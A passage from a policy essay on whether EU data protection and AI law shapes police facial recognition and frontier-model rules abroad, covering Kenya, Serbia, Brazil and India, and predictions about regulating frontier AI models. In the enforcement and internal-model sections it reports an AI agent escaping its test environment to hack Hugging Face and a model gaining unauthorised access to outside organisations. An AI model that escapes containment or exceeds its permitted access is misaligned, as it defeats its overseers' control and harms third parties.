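India's exemption is wider. It covers data processed "in the interest of" preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting any offence or breach of any law (Indian Kanoon, *Section 17 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). It would therefore apply to a search for someone who travelled without a ticket as well as a search for a murderer. The neighbouring exemptions for courts and legal claims require the processing to be "necessary", so the police face a looser test.

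The Indian government can also exempt an entire agency from the act on grounds such as state security or public order. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the act does not require such an exemption to have a time limit, cover only certain kinds of data or come with safeguards. People whose data an exempt agency holds have no right to notice, and India's data protection board cannot hear their complaints. *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) adds that the government has a five-year power to disapply any provision. The act's main duties do not start until 13 May 2027.

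Kenya's exemption is worded more narrowly, but regulations issued in 2021 treat the work of the national security organs as national security processing, and Kenya's constitution lists the police among those organs. The basic data protection principles still apply despite the exemption, so a Kenyan could still argue in court that a police system collects more than it needs, but would find it harder to demand a risk assessment or a copy of the data.

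Serbia is the only one of the four that copied both EU texts, combining them in a single law. Its police may process biometric data only when necessary, and normally only when a law authorises it. However, Serbia has applied to join the EU, and candidates must align their laws with the EU's. CEPA's map of GDPR-style laws includes another candidate, Albania, whose December 2024 law states that it is aligned with the GDPR. The best copies of the police rules thus come from countries that the EU can reward with membership, and that incentive is a different mechanism from the Brussels effect.

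### Kenya's identity card

Kenya's national identity scheme collected biometric data from nearly 38 million people in 2019, using equipment from Idemia. In November 2020 the government announced that it would issue the resulting Huduma cards. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, went to court because nobody had first assessed the risks to people's data, as Kenya's 2019 data protection act requires for high-risk projects.

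The government argued that the act did not apply because officials had collected the data before it came into force. Justice Jairus Ngaah rejected this argument in October 2021. He reasoned that the constitution had protected privacy since 2010 and the act only gave effect to that right, so it could apply to the earlier collection. He quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to carry out an assessment before going further.

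This is a strong example of a copied clause having an effect, because the duty to assess came almost directly from the GDPR and it stopped a government project, though not for good. A new government replaced Huduma with a scheme called Maisha Namba in 2023. The High Court suspended that scheme too that December, again in a dispute over the assessment, but let it resume about two months later.

Katiba Institute also won a case against a company, Tools for Humanity, which is based in San Francisco and Berlin and had offered Kenyans cryptocurrency in return for iris scans. In May 2025 the High Court found that the company had no proper risk assessment and that people paid to agree had not validly consented. The court ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days.

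Neither case concerned the police. Several years before the act, Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telephone company, built a network of about 1,800 cameras for the police in Nairobi and Mombasa. The same argument would be harder to make against that network, because the police could invoke the national security exemption.

### Huawei cameras in Belgrade

In early 2019 Serbian officials announced that they would install about 1,000 Huawei cameras with facial recognition at 800 places in Belgrade. Serbia's new data protection law took effect that August, and the interior ministry sent its risk assessment to the data protection commissioner, Milan Marinović. In November he concluded that the assessment did not meet the law's requirements. The ministry had not established a legal basis for scanning everyone who walked past the cameras.

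The ministry then tried to create one through a draft police law, published in 2021, that would have authorised biometric surveillance in public places. The interior minister withdrew the draft that September after protests from Serbian rights groups and criticism from members of the European Parliament. The government published another draft in December 2022 and withdrew it within weeks.

EU-derived law constrained the police more here than in any of the other cases. It gave the commissioner a formal say before the matching began and required a specific law, which the government then failed to pass. But the police had already put up cameras. During these disputes the ministry said it was not using them for facial recognition, which outsiders could not easily verify. The unresolved question of legal basis still matters because police could search today's footage for faces years later.

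Serbia's EU application probably helped. Members of the European Parliament have more influence over a government that wants to join, and Serbian campaigners could present their objections as European requirements. In a country not seeking membership, a similar law might have led to the same opinion from the regulator but no withdrawal.

### Paraná and the limits of a school case

State prosecutors sued over Paraná's school attendance system in April 2025 under Brazil's data protection law. The court refused to suspend the system, but the ANPD, the country's data protection authority, stopped it in August 2026.

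The EDPB notes that the regulator, ANPD, cannot fine public bodies, which will affect the proceedings now under way. ANPD can still block the education department's use of data or require that the data be deleted.

The police exemption did not apply because taking a school register is not a public security activity. If the state had used the same cameras and software at the school gate solely to find people wanted by the police, it could have argued that most of the law did not apply, and the children would have had less protection.

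Four days after the press investigation into the Paraná schools was published, Representative Ana Paula Lima introduced Bill 1225/2026 in Brazil's Congress, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Fellow's Probe Into European Facial Recognition in Brazilian Schools* (2026). The bill's justification cites the investigation by name. The Pulitzer Center funded the reporting and has an interest in showing results, but the citation is on the public record.

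Bill 1225 would bar schools from using facial recognition as the sole or main way of taking attendance. Schools would have to get consent in a document separate from the enrolment form, and could not link the automatic register directly to welfare payments. Existing systems would have 180 days to comply. The bill would allow facial recognition as a secondary method, so it is more permissive than the Swedish and French decisions the journalists used for comparison.

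Brazilian police have meanwhile expanded their use of facial recognition. In 2025 the federal public defender's office and CESeC, a research centre in Rio de Janeiro, counted 376 active projects that could cover about 83 million people, or 40% of the population.

### Delhi's protesters turn to the constitution

Indians who object to police facial recognition have had to look for a different law. In August 2026 AA Rahim, a member of India's upper house of parliament, asked the Supreme Court to stop Delhi Police from scanning peaceful protests. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports his allegations that officers filmed a student demonstration with drones, smart glasses and a mobile control vehicle, and automatically matched protesters' faces.

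Rahim's petition describes a "complete legal vacuum" and relies on the court's 2017 ruling that the constitution protects privacy. It also cites a reply in which Delhi Police confirmed that they had not assessed the effect on privacy. A missing assessment was enough to quash a government decision in Kenya, but in India it is only supporting evidence for a constitutional claim.

The court agreed to hear the petition alongside earlier ones on the same subject. Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the court asked the central government and the police commissioner to respond, and that Rahim also wants private vendors to permanently delete the data. If Rahim won, the protection would come from Indian constitutional law, with little help from Europe.

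The exemptions are also before the court. Anandan describes a constitutional challenge to the state's powers under the data protection act. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reports that in October the judges asked for a response to a request to suspend the disputed provisions and set a hearing for 17 November.

### Who has copied the ban on live identification?

AI laws could close the gap that data protection laws leave, because the EU's AI Act does apply to the police. Musthafa and Arundhati (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, argue that the Act is already shaping other countries' laws and the policy documents of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. But governments have been much readier to borrow its risk categories than its ban on live facial recognition by the police:

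| Country | Status | Live identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Ban with wide exceptions |
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | No ban; biometric analysis for criminal investigations counts as "high-impact" |
| Vietnam | Law passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | No specific ban |
| Japan | Law passed in May 2025 | No ban, and no penalties for misuse of AI |

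South Korea borrowed the EU's idea that some uses of AI should carry extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties fall mainly on businesses that develop or offer AI. They could improve a product that the police buy without restricting whom the police look for.

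An early draft of Vietnam's AI law followed the EU more closely and banned live identification by police, with exceptions. The law the National Assembly passed omits that ban, though it prohibits some manipulative and deceptive uses of AI. It also excludes systems used solely for defence and security.

Brazil's bill comes closest to the European rule. The Senate's text prohibits live remote biometric identification in public places, then allows it for these purposes:

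- criminal investigations, if a judge approves in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other method would work and the offence is not minor;
- searches for crime victims and missing people, or a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- catching someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- recapturing escaped defendants and carrying out arrest warrants and other court orders.

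The last exception is much broader than any in the AI Act, which limits searches for suspects to a list of serious offences. Under the Brazilian text, any arrest warrant appears to be enough. Brazilian judges can jail people for unpaid child support, so police could scan a carnival crowd for parents who owe it. Finding people with outstanding warrants is already the main selling point of police facial recognition in Brazil, so the bill would permit most of what police now do with the technology.

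### Is copying EU law good for other countries?

*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that the AI Act may well spread and that this could be a problem. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the method of product safety law. A provider checks its system against technical requirements, often without outside inspection, and may then sell it. This method works tolerably well for lifts but is much less suited to deciding whether the police should follow a demonstrator across a city, because a system can meet every accuracy requirement and still be used for repression.

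Almada and Radu also see a risk to the AI convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, was negotiating as they wrote. They accused the EU of pushing the convention towards the AI Act's model, which would give up the chance of a stronger human rights treaty to spread EU law.

Their argument fits the evidence from AI laws so far. Unlike the rest of the AI Act, the rules on live identification by the police are based on the EU's separate power to protect personal data. A country that adopts the Act's general structure of risk categories and provider duties can easily leave out the police rules, as South Korea did.

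Ben Crum, who expects regulators to learn from one another instead of following the EU, would be less troubled by this. On his view, Vietnam's decision to drop the ban could be a legitimate choice for local conditions. His account of how regulators ought to behave is attractive, but it requires someone to look at the results. McNicholas and Crum (Christopher Crum of the Oxford Internet Institute, not Ben) found that the most similar data protection laws came only about three and a half years apart, and concluded that governments mostly imitate one another without waiting to see the results. Learning also works badly for surveillance, because the government that judges the results is often the one carrying out the surveillance.

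The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, objects for a different reason. It calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that poorer countries adopt them under economic pressure, that their firms cannot afford to comply, and that the promised reward seldom comes. Kenya, for example, borrowed heavily from the GDPR although the African Union had already drafted its own data protection convention, and it still has no EU adequacy decision.

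ITIF's complaint about the reward has some merit, though Brazil, one of the countries it listed as still waiting, has since received its decision. ITIF's economic evidence is weaker. It cites a study in which growing data restrictions reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, and the main duties under South Africa's own law began even later, so the figure cannot measure the cost of copying the GDPR.

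ITIF's point about limited resources is harder to dismiss. A small regulator has to choose its cases, and businesses are easier targets than the police. In September 2023 Kenya's data commissioner fined a digital lender, a nightclub and a school that had published pupils' pictures. These were reasonable cases, but they mean that a Nairobi nightclub is more likely to be penalised under the law than the operators of the city's police cameras.

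Burns (2024) argues in *The Real “Brussels Effect” and Responsible Global Use of AI* that EU rules are too weak and that their weaknesses will spread, which is nearly the opposite of ITIF's criticism. He overstates the case when he writes that the AI Act does not ban live identification in public, because the Act bans most police use. But he is right that the Act allows European companies to sell abroad what it restricts at home. Brazil's bill also supports his wider concern, because legislators there kept the European structure of a ban with exceptions but made the exceptions much larger.

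Whether Brazilians would be better off with that bill than with no AI law depends on what the courts would do without it. At present, a Brazilian who objects to police facial recognition can argue that no law authorises it, which was also the commissioner's best argument in Belgrade. The Senate's text would add useful conditions, such as a judge's approval for some investigations, but it would also give the police the legal basis they now lack.

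## What does this predict for rules on frontier AI models?

EU rules will probably influence how AI companies train, test and document the models they sell worldwide, but will do little to control which governments use them or for what. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and a company that has trained one can't cheaply train another for the rest of the world. But it can vary filters, features and release dates by region about as easily as a camera vendor can switch off live matching in Europe with a licence key.

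### Duties on every model, and extra ones for the most capable

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, separately from the products that companies build on them. Labs that supply such models in the EU have had the following duties since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *Article 53* summarises them:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
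- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A lab that releases a model under an open-source licence escapes the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The copyright duty extends furthest beyond Europe. The law firm Steptoe (2024) points out that it applies wherever the training took place, as long as the lab supplies the model in the EU. A lab that copies European newspapers onto servers in California therefore needs a policy for respecting the publishers' opt-outs.

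The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if a lab used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, also requires the lab to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks.

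None of these duties limits who may buy the model, so a lab that has done the tests and the paperwork can sell it to a police force outside Europe.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. If a lab with a systemic-risk model neither follows the Code nor meets a European technical standard, it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to *Article 55* on euaiact.com.

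Under the safety chapter, a lab writes a framework setting out in advance how much risk it will accept. It then sends a report on each model it releases to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that signatories may go on developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The labs make that judgement themselves, though the AI Office can challenge it.

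The first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French lab Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese lab was on the list.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a lab to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

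So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says that labs with systemic-risk models got extra questions. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

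Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The AI Office has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

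### Comparing the two industries

Bradford's five conditions for a Brussels effect apply quite differently to cameras and to frontier models:

| Condition | Surveillance systems | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Many buyers are governments outside Europe, and some vendors have no EU sales | The leading American labs have many European customers; some Chinese labs need none |
| Regulatory capacity | National authorities enforce most of the rules | One EU office supervises the models, with 60 independent experts to advise it |
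| Strict rules | Strict on police use, loose on sales | Strict on documents and tests, silent on who may buy |
| Targets that cannot move away | European police can't move, but police elsewhere are outside the law | European customers can't move, and the copyright duty applies wherever training happens |
| Non-divisibility | Weak, because vendors can switch functions off by customer | Strong for the underlying model, weak for what surrounds it |

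Frontier models do better than surveillance AI on most rows, and non-divisibility makes the largest difference. How much it matters depends on the stage at which the lab has to make the change.

In pretraining, a neural network learns from a very large collection of text, images and other data, which can take months and cost hundreds of millions of euros. Suppose respecting publishers' opt-outs makes a model slightly worse and costs a lab €30 million in sales outside Europe over the model's lifetime, while a second pretraining run without the opt-outs would cost €300 million. The lab would sell the European version everywhere.

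After pretraining, a lab fine-tunes the model, which is a shorter round of training that shapes how it behaves, including which requests it refuses. Making a second version is much cheaper at this stage than at pretraining, and labs already do it. In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when they work with classified material. A lab can therefore pretrain a model once and fine-tune separate versions for any customers it considers worth the effort.

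After training, the lab adds filters, memory, voice and other features and decides who gets an account, and it can vary all of these by country. If an EU rule made a lab withdraw a profitable feature in Europe, the lab would probably keep offering it elsewhere, just as a camera vendor would keep offering live matching.

Test results carry over for a different reason. If a test for the AI Office shows that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the model can do so in Brazil too. Safeguards only for European users would hardly reduce the risk to Europe, because an attacker could use the model in Brazil and release the weapon in Europe. A lab would therefore have a weak argument for limiting safeguards to European users, even though the Act requires it to reduce such risks only "at Union level". In contrast, a camera in Kolkata poses little danger to anyone in Europe, which is one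 reason EU law does not regulate it.

### What labs have kept out of Europe

Labs have often held products back from Europe, but the evidence that the AI Act was the reason is weak:

| Product | Difference in the EU | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Arrived in July, two months after most other countries | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Reached iPhones in the EU in 2025, months late | Apple cited the EU's competition law for digital platforms |
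| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images, 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, mainly over training data |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora, December 2024 | Arrived about three months late | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

All four products came out before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. When the three delayed products arrived, Europeans got much the same thing as everyone else. Labs changed the release date or the licence but not the underlying model, which supports the prediction about divisibility. Some American firms have gone further with other services and made Europe-specific versions to limit the reach of EU digital laws, according to The Brussels Times.

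The Chinese company Tencent has written licences for some of its Hunyuan models that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Other labs can easily do the same, and Weil, an American law firm, advises those that want to stay outside the Act to write contracts that exclude use in the EU. But other companies can still bring these models to Europe. According to BCLP, another law firm, Commission guidelines make a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU responsible for it as the provider.

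The most striking delay in 2026 may have had nothing to do with EU law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Anthropic had restricted access to the Mythos models because of their hacking abilities. In June the US government also ordered a halt to foreign use of Mythos and its sister model Fable. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) sees this as evidence that America needs a more stable system of regulation.

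### Did Brussels cause the safety frameworks?

Most leading labs publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The final Code, which requires signatories to have a framework, came more than a year later.

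In May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models. Meta published its framework in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Since Meta did the same thing as the labs that accepted the Code, the Code is probably not the cause. The influence seems to have run the other way, with European officials writing into the Code what labs in California and London already did.

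The Code may still matter by making the frameworks harder to abandon, because a signatory that weakens its framework has to explain the change to an office that can fine it, whereas a lab can quietly weaken a voluntary promise. The Act's own additions are easier to identify. Labs did not generally publish the training summary that the Commission's template now requires, and anyone in the world can read it.

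American states have meanwhile passed frontier laws that look rather like the Code. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare the EU rules with California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December. The main differences are:

| Rule | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the strictest duties | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
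| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Copyright policy | Yes | No | No |
| Risks from a lab's own use of its models | Disputed if the model is never released | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state |

California's law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York's does much the same. But their resemblance to the EU's rules is not good evidence that the states copied them. The American threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, and California's legislature was working on an earlier frontier bill in February 2024, before the EU adopted the AI Act. New York then aligned its law with California's. Both states and the EU drew on what the labs were doing.

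虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, reports that Illinois's frontier law names the development of a model as a trigger for regulation. EU law is less clear on that point.

### Models that never leave the company

The OpenAI incident raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that a lab uses only internally. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article in the legal magazine Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. The question matters particularly because labs increasingly use their own models to build the next ones.

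The first argument against covering unreleased models is that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The Act regulates products, and a lab that has supplied nothing has no product on the market.

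The opposite case relies largely on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Under the recital, if a lab builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The recital exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights, but says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines also count a model as supplied in the EU if the lab uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others.

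Pistillo tries to reconcile these passages. On this reading, the Act would not cover research and testing before a system goes into internal use, or a system that a lab builds and uses only for scientific research. It would cover a system that engineers use every day to write the code of a commercial product. This reading is sensible, but it leaves a gap for use outside the EU. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, including a lab's own use, "in the Union". Use by engineers in Dublin would easily meet that condition. If everyone who uses the model works in San Francisco, lawyers would have to argue that it is essential to products sold in Europe, or that someone uses its output there. Preambles also don't bind courts in the way that articles do, so the question is likely to stay open until the Court of Justice decides it.

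The Commission has taken a middle position. An official told Euronews that it will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But the Act's main duties are preventive, and an office that can act only after an escape cannot check the lab's containment testing in time to prevent it.

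Whether an incident must be reported depends on the same uncertain boundary. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, according to Euractiv. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Another problem, identified by Kwon and Casper, is that regulators may not even know an internal model exists, whereas customers and journalists find the faults in a model that a lab sells. No reading of Article 2 would solve this. California requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. If a lab applied the same internal checks in all its offices, Europeans would benefit from the Californian rule. Siegmann and Anderljung mentioned a possible "California effect" in 2022, though they meant California's influence on American federal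 law.

### When a general-purpose model watches the cameras

Some general-purpose models can do the work of video analytics. Software takes frames from a recording and converts them into numbers that the model processes much as it processes words. An officer could then ask in plain language for every appearance of a man in a red jacket, without anyone having built a detector for red jackets. A model may also recognise faces that appeared often in its training data. When OpenAI added images to GPT-4 in 2023, it trained the model to refuse most requests to identify people.

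The labs' contracts limit these uses too. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement purposes", which is almost exactly the wording of the AI Act's ban. Their clauses on scoring people by their social behaviour, inferring emotions at work or school and predicting crimes solely from profiling also closely follow Article 5 of the Act. The policies apply to customers worldwide, so a police force in Mumbai that used OpenAI's model for live biometric identification would break its contract, even though neither the AI Act nor India's data protection law prohibits that use.

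This looks like a de facto Brussels effect on the hardest subject, where Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a small chance of one. It still fits the cost theory, because the clause costs OpenAI very little. Few customers would buy a general-purpose model to match faces on live cameras, since specialised software is faster and cheaper.

Like the Act, the wording that OpenAI's 2025 policies borrowed from it mentions live identification but not searches of recordings. OpenAI's 2024 policies had told developers not to use biometric systems for identification, including facial recognition. Adopting the European text may therefore have narrowed the restriction, although the 2025 policies also forbid monitoring or profiling people without their authorisation, which could cover some searches of recordings.

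The other large companies' rules show less European influence, or give way for governments:

- Anthropic's 2025 policy bars using its models for facial recognition and predictive policing. But since 2024 the company has allowed exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. In a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 it refused to allow mass *domestic* surveillance, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work.
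- Microsoft's 2024 terms for its OpenAI service banned facial recognition by American police. The worldwide ban for police covered only live recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras.
- Google deleted a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms in February 2025, two days after the EU's bans took effect.

Amodei's position mainly protects Americans from their own government. It gives foreigners little protection, and EU law does not provide what is missing.

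In practice, even these contracts don't constrain the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A lab can close a customer's account, but it can't disable a copy of the model on a police server.

### Six predictions

These predictions cover the period to the end of 2028:

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Labs will sell the same pretrained models inside and outside the EU, so tests done for the AI Office will describe both | A lab pretrains a separate model for Europe |
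| Safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks will be as strong for ordinary customers outside the EU as inside | An audit or leak shows that a lab weakens them by region |
| When EU law restricts a feature that makes money, labs will restrict it only in Europe | A lab withdraws a profitable feature worldwide and cites an EU rule, with no similar American law in force |
| EU rules will not stop police or security agencies outside Europe from using frontier models in ways that Article 5 bans | A lab refuses or ends such a contract and cites the AI Act or a clause copied from it |
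| American states will copy one another's frontier laws more than the Code | Several states adopt the EU's 10^25 threshold, or accept a report written for the AI Office as compliance |
| The AI Office will act against an unreleased model only after an incident affects Europe | It orders a lab to change or stop using a model that has had no effect outside the lab |

The fourth prediction has the most evidence, because every part of the surveillance record supports it. The second is the least certain, because labs compete on speed and a regional switch is easy to hide.

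The first two predictions could come true even if EU law had no effect, since labs would pretrain once and block weapons requests anyway. Comparing labs is a better test of causation. If signatories of the Code started to pay for more outside testing while Meta and other non-signatories did not, and the signatories' new tests covered models sold everywhere, the Code would deserve some credit.

### Objections

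American pressure could weaken the EU rules before they have much effect. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk surveillance systems amid tariff threats, and lobbyists could try to get the duties for models postponed too. The evidence so far is mixed, because enforcement of the model duties began on time in August 2026, and the first requests went out three weeks later.

A conflict with US security policy may matter more than tariffs. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a new American framework that amounts to licensing AI models, and asks whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The Trump administration had not published the framework by mid-October. If it does prevent sharing, the AI Office could require a lab to provide a model for testing when Washington forbids it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought an American rival to the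 Brussels effect unlikely because they didn't expect the United States to pass stricter laws. The June directive on Mythos and Fable suggests that a government can restrict models abroad without passing such laws.

Labs could also leave Europe, or release their best models there last. Leaving to avoid the model duties would be expensive for a lab with substantial European sales. Suppose a lab earns 15% of its revenue in the EU. The maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is then a fifth of one year's European revenue, so even a lab that expected to pay it once would normally do better to stay. A recall would cost more than the fine, but leaving would also take the lab's models off the European market. Leaving is easier for open-weight labs, which may earn nothing from European downloads and can exclude European users with one sentence in a licence.

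The most serious objection is that the surveillance record is the wrong guide. Herta and Hikvision sell to governments that want more surveillance, while much of the labs' business comes from the public and from companies, whose opinion of a product affects its sales. For those customers, the better precedent is the GDPR's effect on websites, which was larger than any effect on police cameras, though it partly faded within months. The predictions about testing and features don't depend on the camera cases, because they follow from the cost of a second version.

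The camera cases are directly relevant to the fourth prediction because both involve the same kind of customer. An intelligence agency buying a frontier model has the same reasons as a railway police force to want fewer limits, and more money to pay for a version without them.
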